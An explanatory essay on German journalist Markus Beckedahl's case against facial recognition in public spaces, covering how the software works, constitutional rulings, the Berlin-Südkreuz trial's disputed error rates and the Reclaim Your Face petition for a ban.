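# Markus Beckedahl's opposition to facial recognition in public spaces

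## Who is Markus Beckedahl, and why does he oppose facial recognition in public spaces?

Markus Beckedahl is a German journalist and digital rights campaigner. In 2002 he founded netzpolitik.org, a donation-funded news site on surveillance, data protection and internet policy, and he led it until July 2022. He also co-founded re:publica, a conference on the internet and society, and heads its programme. By 2013 he was chair of Digitale Gesellschaft, an association that campaigns for civil rights online. More recently he founded the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy), through which he wants to explain digital rights to a wider public and reduce large technology companies' influence on the debate about the digital future.

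Beckedahl has focused on state surveillance from the start. He and his colleague Andre Meister published *Überwachtes Netz*, a book on surveillance that includes his chapter calling for asylum for Edward Snowden, the American intelligence whistleblower. In 2015, the federal prosecutor general opened a treason investigation into both men after Netzpolitik.org published internal papers on the domestic intelligence service's plans to monitor more of the internet. The case was in the headlines for several days that August, according to *Die Kontrolle fehlt*, an interview with Beckedahl (Park, 2015). The case collapsed, and the prosecutor general lost his job.

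There is little in Beckedahl's own words on facial recognition itself. The main text is his speech *Dankesrede zur Verleihung des Fritz-Bauer-Preises der Humanistischen Union* (2021), which he gave in Berlin on 11 September 2021 when netzpolitik.org received the prize from the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties association. He said a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public space was urgently needed. Campaigners use "biometric mass surveillance" to mean systems that capture the bodily features of everyone in a place, whether or not they are suspected of anything.

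### From a face to an alarm

A facial recognition system first finds the faces in a picture. This step, called detection, can put a box around each face in a crowd, but it doesn't identify anyone. The software then straightens and crops each face and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a biometric template. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person, even if the light or the haircut has changed, and less similar lists for pictures of different people.

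The system then compares the new template with each stored one and produces a similarity score. A match is never certain, so the operator has to choose a threshold, a score above which the system raises an alarm. Jungle World, a German weekly, wrote in 2018 that a low threshold makes the system confuse too many people with one another, while a strict one makes it miss too many wanted people. The hit rate is the share of people on a watch list whom the system recognises when they pass. The false alarm rate is the share of people not on the list whom it wrongly flags. With the same software and camera, moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. Improving both requires better software or better pictures.

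Unlocking a phone uses the same steps, but it compares one face with one template, which the phone's owner chose to store. This is verification, and defenders of the technology sometimes point to how relaxed people are about using it on their phones. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, contrasts this with identification, where the system compares a face with a whole database, such as a police collection, to find out who the person is. Verification is voluntary and the data stay on the device, whereas identification in a station or a square can happen without the person's knowledge, and the system has to process every face that passes to find the few on its list. Each name added to the list also adds another chance of a mistaken match.

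Police can use facial recognition in real time or retrospectively, on recorded images. Campaigners have tended to talk about live cameras, but retrospective recognition needs no special camera. Rochel (2026) reports in *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* that a police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists in the southern German city of Ulm allegedly used facial recognition to identify people who had merely attended a demonstration. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, an organisation that brings civil rights cases to court, considers this unlawful and calls it a fishing expedition.

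### The street as the measure

In his 2021 speech, Beckedahl begins his argument against facial recognition with online surveillance. He complains that companies and intelligence services track people online without their knowledge, and says this must stop because nobody is under total surveillance in public spaces either. He then concedes that this comparison may not hold for long. He says that video surveillance with automated facial recognition was no longer science fiction, and that a governing party was demanding it in that autumn's election campaign. He follows this directly with a call for a ban.

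Beckedahl does not spell out his argument, but it seems to be that people can normally walk through a city without anyone recording who they are and where they go, and that a free society depends on this anonymity. He seems to consider it so important that it should be the standard on the internet too. On this view, cameras that identify everyone would abolish it, so the state should not be allowed to install them.

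The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and a sceptic has a decent reply to it. People on a street are already visible to others. Shopkeepers and police officers look at faces all day, and officers memorise photographs of wanted people. If a computer does the same thing faster and deletes every unmatched face within a fraction of a second, no person ever learns that an innocent passer-by was there, and it is hard to say what she has lost.

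German constitutional law gives an unusually direct answer to this. Beckedahl did not cite it in the speech, but most German arguments on the subject rest on it. In a 1983 ruling on a planned national census, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to informational self-determination from the general right of personality, which it bases on human dignity and the free development of the person. Under this right, each person may in principle decide when and within what limits others learn and use facts about their life. The state may restrict the right only for an overriding public interest, under a clear law, and in a proportionate way.

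The court has changed its mind about whether a scan restricts this right if it is deleted instantly. Both rulings concerned police cameras on German roads, which read the number plate of each passing car, compare it with lists of wanted vehicles and delete it at once if there is no match. In 2008 the court held that drivers whose plates produced no match suffered no interference with their right. In December 2018, in a case about Bavaria's rules, it reversed this and held that the check interferes with every driver's right. The judges reasoned that the police deliberately include all drivers, because checking everyone is the only way to find the few they want. They added that people must be able to move about without the state registering them at will and without feeling constantly watched.

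If the ruling also applies to faces, a scan has legal significance even when it finds no match and the data is deleted. The argument seems stronger for faces than for plates, because people cannot leave their faces at home as they can a car, or exchange them for others, and a plate identifies a person only indirectly, through the vehicle. D64 (2024), a German digital policy association, emphasizes the permanence of faces in its statement supporting a ban, but Beckedahl does not in his 2021 speech.

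But the ruling does not give him a ban. The court found an interference, but it allowed plate scanning for sufficiently weighty purposes and struck down parts of the state laws that went further. A government could make a similar argument for face scanning if it were limited to serious crimes and a short watch list, with immediate deletion. German courts have had few occasions to decide how far that argument extends. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, a legal study largely completed in December 2022, still described public use of the technology in Germany as a matter of individual instances.

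### Powers that only grow

Most of Beckedahl's speech is about the expansion of surveillance powers, and this is his best-supported argument. He says that in the twenty years since the attacks of 11 September 2001, German politicians have discussed these powers only in order to extend them. In his account, the Constitutional Court cannot keep up. It finds almost every surveillance law it reviews at least partly unconstitutional, but the government quickly introduces a new one that goes right up to the limits the judges have just set, and someone has to sue again. One of his examples is a law that greatly widened automated access to biometric data for all police forces, the intelligence services and other authorities. He and his fellow complainants had been waiting years for the court to hear their case against it.

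He sees the same pattern in the response to Snowden's 2013 revelations of how much of the world's communications American and allied agencies were collecting. Beckedahl says governments treated the revelations as a feasibility study instead of a warning, and Germany later legalized much of what its foreign intelligence service had been doing.

Applied to cameras, the reasoning would be that surveillance powers expand in practice once granted, and that courts correct the excesses late and only in part. A narrow permission for facial recognition would therefore not stay narrow, so the time to refuse it would be before the first system is installed. Beckedahl does not spell out each of these steps for facial recognition, but his demand makes most sense if he accepts them.

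The worry may apply especially to cameras, because the cameras, cables and storage are the expensive part of a surveillance system. Once these are in place, operators need only a new watch list to look for different people, or new software to look for different things. AlgorithmWatch notes that many modern cameras already have a recognition function built in.

Still, one could conclude from the same history that Germany should regulate facial recognition tightly and let judges decide the borderline cases. If the court strikes down part of nearly every surveillance law, then judicial control has some effect, and a government that drafts its next bill to stay within the court's limits is respecting them, however grudgingly. The laws that reach the court are also not a fair sample, since campaigners pick the ones they expect to beat. Nor is it obvious that a ban would hold where a strict rule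 would not, since parliament could repeal the ban just as it could loosen the rule.

Judges cannot easily undo what is done with a system while a case is pending, so the delay that Beckedahl complains of matters a good deal. It matters even more where the courts are weak. In 2025 Hungary's government banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. AlgorithmWatch discusses the plan in *Face recognition as a Trojan horse*. The Hungarian case is a very clear example, from inside the European Union, of a tool promoted as protection against crime being used against a peaceful assembly.

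Germany has nothing comparable, but it is moving in the direction Beckedahl described. On 10 July 2026 the Bundestag approved the use of AI cameras at railway stations. Schwarzbeck (2026) writes in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, a commentary for netzpolitik.org, that until about a year earlier automated video surveillance of public space had existed in Germany only in Mannheim, and further tools are to follow. Some AI cameras only classify movements, such as a fall or a punch, without identifying anyone. On the expansion argument, that is little reassurance, because the cameras will already be in place when somebody proposes adding facial recognition.

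### Nothing to hide

In a short 2015 post, *Edward Snowden über „Ich hab nichts zu verbergen“*, Beckedahl rejected the most common popular defence of surveillance, that honest people have nothing to fear from it. He called this "nothing to hide" argument nonsense and shared a comparison of Snowden's. Snowden had written that not caring about privacy because you have nothing to hide is like not caring about free speech because you have nothing to say. The point is that a right protects a society even when a particular person doesn't currently need it.

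The usual explanation of how surveillance harms honest people is the chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they think someone is observing them. Beckedahl came close to this idea in 2021, when he said that the treason laws hang over investigative journalists like a sword of Damocles, but he was talking about criminal law, not cameras. The Constitutional Court had made the general argument in 1983. The judges wrote that someone who expects the authorities to register her attendance at a meeting may stay away, and that this harms democracy as well as her.

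Researchers can test this prediction about behaviour. In the best-known attempt, *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. If Snowden's revelations in June 2013 made people fear that the agencies were watching what they read, views of these articles should have dropped after that date, even though reading an encyclopaedia is lawful. Views fell by between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and the earlier upward trend turned downward.

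It is unclear how far Penney's findings apply to railway stations. He studied a sudden worldwide scandal, whereas people stop noticing a camera on a wall. It is also easy to avoid a web page, but a commuter has to catch her train even if the station has cameras. An effect would be more likely at demonstrations, where attendance is optional and being recognised can have harmful consequences, but his figures don't indicate how large it would be.

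A more awkward objection comes from within the civil liberties movement. *Der Überwachungsstaat*, a Humanistische Union essay on the surveillance state, observes that nobody can see, hear or feel secret surveillance, so the fear of it must come from public debate, which critics of surveillance help to shape. Penney's result fits this rather well, since the agencies had been collecting data for years and readers changed their habits only after newspapers reported it. Campaigners who warn that cameras will frighten people off the streets may therefore cause some of that fear themselves. But this does not make the effect any less real, and keeping quiet about a surveillance system would be a poor way to address it.

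Individual cases at least show that the fear exists. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Ein Mensch muss ins Gefängnis, weil er sein Gesicht schützte*, describes a student who covered his face at a demonstration because he feared that political opponents would film him and identify him with facial recognition. German law forbids masks at demonstrations, and he now has to go to prison. He still attended, so this is not a chilling effect in the strict sense, though his sentence may deter others from demonstrating. A ban on police cameras would not have helped him, because the people he feared were private opponents.

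### Whose face the software gets wrong

Opponents of facial recognition commonly argue that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, but Beckedahl does not use this argument in the speech. The German alliance Gesichtserkennung stoppen ("Stop facial recognition") includes discrimination among its objections, which are set out in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), the journal of an association of computer scientists. Digitale Gesellschaft, which Beckedahl used to chair, belongs to the alliance, so this is the association's position but not necessarily his.

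There is good evidence that facial recognition makes more errors with some groups than with others. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms confused two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. In database searches, black women had the highest rate of false matches. False matches are the most important error for a police watch list because they can lead officers to stop the wrong person.

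The same tests also show why unequal errors are a weak argument for a ban. The gaps varied enormously between products. Several algorithms developed in Asia showed no such disadvantage for Asian faces, which suggests that the training data were at fault, and some of the most accurate search algorithms had hardly any measurable gap between groups. Anyone who opposes the technology because of unequal errors would have to drop the objection once a vendor fixed them. Beckedahl's own objections apply even if the software works well, because a system that recognised everybody perfectly would end unobserved movement more thoroughly and be more tempting to extend.

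## What did the Südkreuz trial show, and did it bear out the criticism?

Much of the German argument over facial recognition, unlike Beckedahl's objections, was about how well the software works. It centred on a year-long trial at Berlin-Südkreuz railway station. The interior ministry declared the trial a success. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, replied that the results had been manipulated to look less disastrous.

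### How the police ran the trial

The interior ministry planned the project with the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, who are in charge of railway security. The government described the set-up in *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2017), a written answer to Green members of parliament. The Federal Police rented three commercial systems and connected them to the station's existing cameras. The suppliers were Dell, Elbex and L-1 Identity Solutions, according to *Imminent dystopia?* (Eireiner, 2020), a study of German media coverage of the trial.

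The trial began on 1 August 2017 with 275 volunteers, all adults who used the station regularly. The number later rose to 312. Each received a 25-euro voucher, and those who walked through most often could win prizes such as an Apple Watch. The police put the volunteers' photographs on a mock watch list and gave each volunteer a transponder that recorded when they passed through the test area. By comparing these records with the software's alarms, the testers could see whom it had missed. Blue markings showed travellers where the cameras were scanning faces, and people who objected could take a route marked in white. The software scanned everyone who stayed on the blue side, including people who had not volunteered.

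The police had planned to stop after six months, but the ministry extended the trial to 31 July 2018. The watch list held good photographs for the first six months. For the second six, the police replaced them with stills from the station's own cameras, to imitate the poor pictures they often have of wanted people.

Deutsche Bahn led a separate test of behaviour recognition, which began in June 2019. The software scanned for people lying on the ground, abandoned luggage and crowds, and actors played some of the scenes. The interior ministry had told parliament that the test would not involve facial recognition, although DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) describes it as another facial recognition test.

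### What the critics expected

Beckedahl does not seem to have written about the trial himself, but netzpolitik.org covered it repeatedly while he was in charge. Its journalist Markus Reuter objected in 2017 that the ministry had not specified in advance what would count as success. In its answer to the Greens, the government set no target for recognition rates and wrote that the trial would succeed if it showed significant added value for police work. This supports Reuter's objection, since such a loose criterion is rather hard to fail.

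In 2018 Constanze Kurz interviewed Ulrich Schellenberg, president of the German Bar Association, for the site, and FIfF-Kommunikation (2018) reprinted the interview. Schellenberg hoped that Horst Seehofer, the new interior minister, would publish the actual results and not approve them too quickly. According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, the Federal Police were already reporting positive findings by that August, although they were still evaluating the data.

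Eireiner examined 31 news articles, commentaries and blog posts from February 2017 to November 2018, including some from netzpolitik.org. She found all of them critical in tone, to varying degrees. Writers often set "us", the public, against a vaguely defined "they", and several invoked Orwell or Kafka. Much of the criticism concerned what such systems might one day do, such as predict who will commit a crime. Eireiner calls her study exploratory and warns that the tone of the coverage does not show that society as a whole was opposed.

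The trial could test accuracy, but it could not confirm or refute most of these fears. It could not measure a chilling effect, because the government had excluded changes in travellers' behaviour from the project. The public also learned little about whether errors were more common for some groups. When members of parliament asked for a breakdown of the volunteers by skin colour, age and sex, the government replied only that the volunteers mirrored the station's travellers.

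### One alarm or three

The ministry published the Federal Police's final report in October 2018. Its main figures appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), in which the government answers questions from the Left party. When the police counted an alarm from any one of the three systems, the hit rate was 76.7 percent and the false alarm rate 0.67 percent with good photographs, compared with over 80 percent and 0.34 percent with camera stills. When they counted only alarms on which the systems agreed, the hit rate with camera stills fell to about two thirds and the false alarm rate to 0.00018 percent.

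The hit rate and the false alarm rate rise or fall together, depending on how many systems have to agree. Suppose that three systems each recognise 70 percent of wanted people and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of everyone else. If one alarm is enough, the hit rate rises because a wanted person gets through only when all three systems miss her. The false alarm rate also rises, towards 0.3 percent, because any of the three can flag an innocent person. If all three systems have to agree, both rates fall, because a single miss lets a wanted person through and an innocent person is flagged only when every system makes the same mistake.

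At Südkreuz, requiring the systems to agree cut false alarms by a factor of almost 1,900 and lost less than a quarter of the hits. A likely reason is that the systems tended to miss the same people, such as those looking down at a phone, but each confused different pairs of faces.

The results for the individual systems are harder to establish because the sources conflict. The Left's members of parliament give 68.5 percent as the average hit rate of the single systems in the first six months. Eurozine's *The end of anonymity* gives the same number for the best of the three, and Eireiner, citing the Chaos Computer Club, gives a range from 12 to 65.8 percent. No single system can have done better than the combined figure of 76.7 percent in those months, since that figure includes every system's hits.

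### The quarrel over the headline

The ministry publicly claimed a hit rate of 80 percent and one false alarm per 1,000 people (0.1 percent), DW reported. Neither way of combining the three systems produces both figures. The 0.1 percent looks more like the rate of a single system, because if the three rarely made the same mistake, each would account for about a third of the combined false alarm rate of 0.34 percent. The ministry may therefore have paired the hit rate of all three systems with the false alarm rate of one, unless a single system reached 80 percent on its own in the second half of the trial.

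The Chaos Computer Club called the results unconvincing and deliberately embellished, and objected that only the combination of three systems had produced such high hit rates. The campaign group Endstation dismissed the combination in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) as a conjuring trick that made one good system out of three bad ones. This seems too harsh, because combining systems is a respectable technique as long as one also reports the extra false alarms and pays for three systems. The government had no estimate of what that would cost.

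The police's setup of the second half of the trial is a bigger problem. Their stills came from the same cameras later used to recognise the volunteers, so angle and lighting probably matched better than they would with a picture from elsewhere. The police also stored several stills of each person. This could explain why the hit rate went up when the pictures supposedly got worse. The government replied that other stations have similar cameras and that the stills could just as well have come from there. But the trial didn't use stills from other stations, so nobody knows what the hit rate would have been with them.

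The Left's members of parliament asked whether the volunteers might have looked straight into the cameras more often than other travellers, and Endstation objected that the prizes encouraged them to cooperate. The government answered that when volunteers asked, it had told them to behave naturally, and that it saw no reason to expect different results in real use. Occasional checks suggested that hats and scarves did not generally prevent recognition, but the police did not measure this systematically. The trial also did not cover people who hide their faces on purpose, as one would expect many of the people the police are looking for to do.

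Besides citing percentages, the Bundesministerium des Innern argued in *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018) that the trial had succeeded because products already on the market could help the police in their searches. The government added that people watching monitors lose concentration after about 20 minutes, so conventional cameras need this kind of support. It suggested that after a terrorist attack the police might accept more false alarms for a better chance of finding the suspect. Software that finds even two thirds of the people on a list is a real improvement on a tired officer watching many screens, but whether it is worth having also depends on how many other people it flags.

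### Ten wanted people among 90,000 travellers

Suppose that 90,000 people pass through a station in a day and 10 of them are on the watch list. With a hit rate of 80 percent, the system correctly reports 8 of the 10. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it also wrongly reports about 90 of the other 89,990. Only 8 of the about 98 alarms are correct, even though both rates sound good, because so few of the travellers are on the watch list. The same calculation with the trial's figures gives a wide range of results.

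| Figures used | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's headline | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | about 90 |
| Good photographs, any system | 76.7% | 0.67% | about 8 | about 600 |
| Camera stills, any system | over 80% | 0.34% | about 8 | about 300 |
| Camera stills, systems agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% | 6 or 7 | about one every six days |

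The number of wanted people is invented, but the number of false alarms is of a realistic order of magnitude. According to the government, 106,000 people passed through the station each day, and the test cameras captured about 26,000 of them. At the false-alarm rates measured when one alarm was enough, those cameras alone would have flagged roughly 90 to 170 innocent people a day. More cameras or a longer watch list would mean more alarms. The Federal Police had in mind a list of about 600 Islamists they considered dangerous, around twice as many people as in the trial.

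Both critics and journalists have misread these rates. A hit rate of 80 percent means that the system overlooks 20 percent of the people on the watch list, or two people in the example above. An article in Eurozine treats it as meaning that 18,000 of 90,000 passengers would be falsely identified. *Privacy, bias and safety* (Meyer, 2020) contrasts the London police's claim of 0.1 percent false alarms with an independent evaluation that found their system wrong 81 percent of the time, as if one of the figures had to be false. Both can be true, because the police divided the errors by all the faces scanned, while the evaluators divided them by the alarms. In the same example, 92 percent of alarms would be wrong even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

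In the last row of the table, where the systems have to agree, nearly all the alarms are correct, which largely removes the critics' objection that the police would be swamped with errors. However, a third of the wanted people walk past unnoticed. The rate of 0.00018 percent is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only about four false alarms in the roughly two million passages the police checked in the second half of the trial. Still, even ten times as many would be manageable. The Federal Police leaned towards counting an alarm from any one system instead, because they wanted the extra hits.

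### The officer at the monitor

The ministry replied to this arithmetic that the system would only alert the police and an officer would assess every alarm. If the officer sees that the two faces differ, nothing further happens to the traveller. This safeguard is reasonable, and it might work for 90 alarms a day, or about four an hour. At 600 a day, an alarm arrives about every two and a half minutes around the clock, and the officer has to decide before the person boards a train.

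The police did not test this step, so nobody knows how well officers would do. The travellers they have to judge are also the difficult cases, because they look enough like a wanted person to fool the software. Members of parliament suggested that longer lists would make the check harder. The government answered that an officer compares only two pictures however many the database holds, but a longer list is more likely to contain someone who resembles the traveller.

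An officer who is unsure would probably stop the person and ask for identification. For most people this would mean a few unpleasant minutes and perhaps a missed train. They would also have to answer to the police in front of other passengers because of a resemblance, and someone who looks like a wanted person could go through it again on the next journey. Officers also mistake people for suspects without software, as the government observed, but an officer with a few memorised photographs doesn't inspect 90,000 faces a day.

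### What better software changes

The Südkreuz figures are now old. The London Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) lists ten false alarms among more than three million faces scanned in a year, or about 0.0003 percent. At that rate the imaginary station would have around two false alarms a week. The force's own figures leave out the hit rate, because wanted people don't carry transponders and nobody can count those the cameras missed. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the unequal error rates that NIST found in 2019.

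Results like these seriously weaken the claim that live facial recognition overwhelms the police with mistakes. Other forces may not do as well, because results depend on the product, the threshold and the pictures. Verfassungsblog's *„Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch“* (2026) criticises a German bill on searching for faces in internet images for not specifying how reliable the systems must be or who has to check the matches.

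A more accurate system would not resolve the other objections, because it would scan just as many people and store the same kind of data. In 2017 the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, the city's data protection commissioner, warned that people can hardly avoid a system that works without their knowledge, and that someone whose biometric template is stolen cannot change their face.

### The plan for 135 stations

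Seehofer drew the opposite conclusion from the trial and said the system had worked well enough for broad use. In early 2020 his ministry was working on a police law that would have allowed facial recognition at about 135 railway stations. Netzpolitik.org, which Beckedahl still led, joined the activist groups opposing the plan, according to a Euractiv report republished by Proto Thema.

In late January the ministry removed the permission from the bill. A few days earlier Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, had said there was no legal basis for automated facial recognition in public spaces and warned of a chilling effect on demonstrations. Statewatch's *German authorities improve face recognition* cast doubt on whether the ministry had given up, because it believed existing police law already allowed the automatic evaluation of camera images. In 2018, though, the ministry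 had promised to propose a specific law before any regular use.

The false alarms do not seem to have determined whether the ministry would use the technology. A spokesperson told Meyer that the trial had produced a minimal percentage of false positives and that the technology was ready. The ministry first wanted to be sure that citizens accepted it.

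## Why did Reclaim Your Face demand a ban instead of stricter rules?

On 9 January 2020, five German organisations launched the alliance Gesichtserkennung stoppen and demanded that Germany ban facial recognition. This went further than the interior ministry's decision about two weeks later to take the technology out of its police bill. The five were the Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft, Digitalcourage, Digitale Freiheit and FIfF, an association of computer scientists whose journal FIfF-Kommunikation printed the founding statement. They conceded that making stations safer was a sensible aim. Their main objection was that the cameras capture the bodily data of everyone who walks past and compare it with databases, even when no one is suspected of anything and possibly without anyone noticing. San Francisco and other American cities had already banned their authorities from doing this.

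Reclaim Your Face made the same demand at the European level. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had called for a ban in a position paper in May 2020, as Montag, Mcleod and colleagues (2021) note in *Mehr und mehr biometrische Massenüberwachung in der EU*. That November, 12 groups from the network launched the campaign. EDRi's *Campaign "Reclaim Your Face" calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) compares the cameras to a stranger who constantly follows us and notes what we do and where we go, which nobody would accept from a person. In February 2021 the campaigners opened a European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition. The European Commission has to respond to an initiative that gathers a million valid signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries, but it does not have to propose a law.

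Beckedahl does not seem to have written, signed or spoken for either campaign, but he shared their main demand. He called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in a September 2021 speech, while the campaigners were still collecting signatures. Digitale Gesellschaft, which he co-founded, was one of the three groups leading the campaign in Germany. Netzpolitik.org is not on Reclaim Your Face's list of members and partners, but its reporting was useful to the campaigners. In November 2020 its reporters revealed that Karlsruhe wanted cameras that would flag conspicuous behaviour in the city centre. The local branch of the Chaos Computer Club intervened, and the city dropped the plan in May 2021, according to Reclaim Your Face.

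### What the petition would have prohibited

In its slogan, the campaign called for a ban, but the official text of the petition is less clear. The organisers submitted a first version in October 2020. The day before the campaign's public launch, the Commission told them it could not register the full text, because a citizens' initiative may only request new EU laws and they had also asked for research and legal proceedings against member states.

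The amended version, which appears in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021* (2021), first calls on the Commission to "strictly regulate" biometric technologies. It then calls for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics which can lead to unlawful mass surveillance". The ban would apply to companies and the state, and to trials as well as regular use, so it would have covered a test like the one at Südkreuz.

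On its own, this wording is rather circular. It prohibits "unlawful" surveillance, and a further clause limits the prohibition to systems that can interfere with people's rights unnecessarily or disproportionately. A government that considered its own cameras necessary and proportionate could have agreed to all of it.

The annex, reprinted in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, is much firmer. It calls for a law against biometric identification and profiling in all publicly accessible spaces, including online, on the grounds that these are inherently disproportionate. It makes no exception for the police and does not distinguish between real-time and retrospective identification.

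In the annex, the organisers asked only for strict safeguards on all other uses. Unlocking a phone with one's face, using ordinary video cameras and comparing an arrested suspect's photograph with a police database would presumably have stayed legal. The organisers therefore wanted a ban in public spaces and stricter rules elsewhere. They also asked that member states report any use of such technology to the data protection authorities, who would check in advance whether it was proportionate. This request fits badly with the ban, because there would be nothing to check if no use could ever be proportionate.

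### Eight percent of a million

Reclaim Your Face's petition had 31,284 signatures after eleven days and 70,864 in early May 2022. When the collection closed on 1 August 2022, it had "almost 80 thousand", according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany. The total was about 8 percent of the number needed to require a response from the Commission, even though the Commission had given the organisers more than five extra months because of the pandemic.

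About two fifths of the signatures arrived in those first eleven days, which suggests the campaign quickly reached people who already followed its member organisations and then struggled to reach anyone else. The organisers explained the low total partly by their refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media. They said only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used such advertising. They also had little money, having declared less than 47,000 euros in funding by August 2021. EU rules also required them to ask each signatory for an address and date of birth or an identity number, which was awkward for a campaign aimed at people who worry about their data.

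The result is therefore weak evidence that Europeans did not care. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Überwachungspläne* (2026) reports that an ordinary online petition against the German interior minister's surveillance plans collected around 150,000 signatures in just over a week in 2026. But the campaigners' own evidence of public support is also weak. The annex cites a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which 83 percent of Europeans opposed sharing data about their face with the authorities. Someone who opposes sharing their own data might still want the police to scan a station for a kidnapper.

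### The scan comes first

Facial recognition software has to process every face in a crowd to find a few matches, so if the scan itself is the harm, only a ban can prevent it. Most safeguards take effect only after the scan. Deleting the templates limits what anyone can do with them later, and an officer who checks each alarm may prevent a wrongful stop, but by then the system has already processed the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

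The Constitutional Court's 2018 decision on scanning number plates supports only half of this argument, since the judges counted every scan as an interference but still allowed scanning for important purposes. To justify a ban, campaigners have to show either that no purpose is important enough or that rules limiting the technology to important purposes will not work.

In the annex, the organisers assert the first and argue mostly for the second. EU law already treats biometric data as especially sensitive and allows their use only where strictly necessary. The organisers complain that these principles have broad exceptions, and that many authorities set up systems with no sign of having assessed the risks first. One of the campaign's examples is the Italian city of Como, which installed facial recognition and tested it for months without a clear legal basis. Italy's data protection authority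 told the city to turn it off.

The Como case could equally support the existing rules, since the regulator enforced them. But it became public only because the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, and the magazine *Wired Italy* investigated it and obtained documents through freedom of information requests. Most cities will not get that much attention. A ban would be easier to enforce, because a regulator would only have to establish that a system identifies people in public, not argue with the city about whether the system was necessary. This seems to be the best practical reason for preferring a ban, and it holds even if some scans are proportionate.

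### What a ban would give up

The argument about timing does not apply to a judge's order, which comes before the scan and could restrict the cameras to one station for one afternoon. Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber, who studied the regulation of facial recognition for the Bavarian research institute bidt, argue that narrow use under such an order can be proportionate.

The campaigners would answer that people in the station are still scanned without cause, and that narrow exceptions tend to become broad. The first answer is not very convincing, because an hour of scanning to find a known bomber is hard to equate with permanent scanning of a whole city. The Constitutional Court's reasoning on number plates suggests that it would see a difference too. The second answer is a prediction about politics. If it is right, one can accept that bidt's narrow exception would be harmless and still vote against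 it, because parliament would broaden it.

Supporters of the technology usually point to terrorists and abducted children. In August 2026 Manuel Hagel, the interior minister of Baden-Württemberg, called for remote biometric identification to prevent terrorism, and the state's data protection commissioner warned that errors would have serious consequences (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Datenschützer warnt vor biometrischer Echtzeit-Erkennung*, 2026). The German alliance had replied to such proposals in 2020 that the technology was unsuitable, and unnecessary because crime was falling. Both arguments are weaker now, because the software has improved a great deal and a falling crime rate doesn't help find a child who has just been abducted.

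Cameras can recognise an attacker only if the police already know who he is and have his picture, so they cannot help in many attacks. They could recognise an abducted child, however, because parents can supply a recent photograph within minutes. The petition and its annex do not discuss such cases. Campaigners who want a ban without exceptions should probably admit that it could occasionally lead to a death, and argue that it is still justified, as societies do with other limits on police powers.

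In Germany, journalists used PimEyes, a search engine for faces on the internet, to find Daniela Klette, who was wanted as an alleged member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. The police later arrested her in Berlin with the help of local sources, according to Biometric Update, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. A police union representative complained that officers were not allowed to use a tool anyone else could use. The annex covers online identification, so it would have prohibited such searches for everyone.

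But PimEyes could find Klette only because it had also analysed the faces of a great many people who were not wanted for anything. Netzpolitik.org, then led by Beckedahl, had investigated PimEyes in 2020. Citing this research, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg warned that such search engines remove people's anonymity in public and can identify demonstrators. In the press release *Gesichtserkennung in Europa aussetzen!* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2020), the commissioner called for a suspension of facial recognition in Europe.

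The powers police sought after the Klette case also support the campaigners' prediction. Friedo de Vries, the head of Lower Saxony's state criminal police, wanted to be able to search by face for anyone who could be sentenced to more than a year in prison. In Germany that includes ordinary theft, so a debate that began with an alleged terrorist had soon moved to a power that would cover shoplifters. The police were not united, though. At a Bundestag hearing in 2024, police and activists both supported a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, according to heise online's *Data protection amendment*.

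A different objection is that the campaigners were asking the wrong legislature. Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, warned that an EU-wide rule could weaken stricter national protection. EU laws that harmonise the rules of the single market can prevent member states from keeping stricter rules, and the Commission named the single market as one possible legal basis for the law the petition requested. A complete ban could not have this effect, because no national law could be stricter. But governments and the European Parliament could negotiate the ban down to a list of conditions, which would then also bind the countries that wanted stricter rules.

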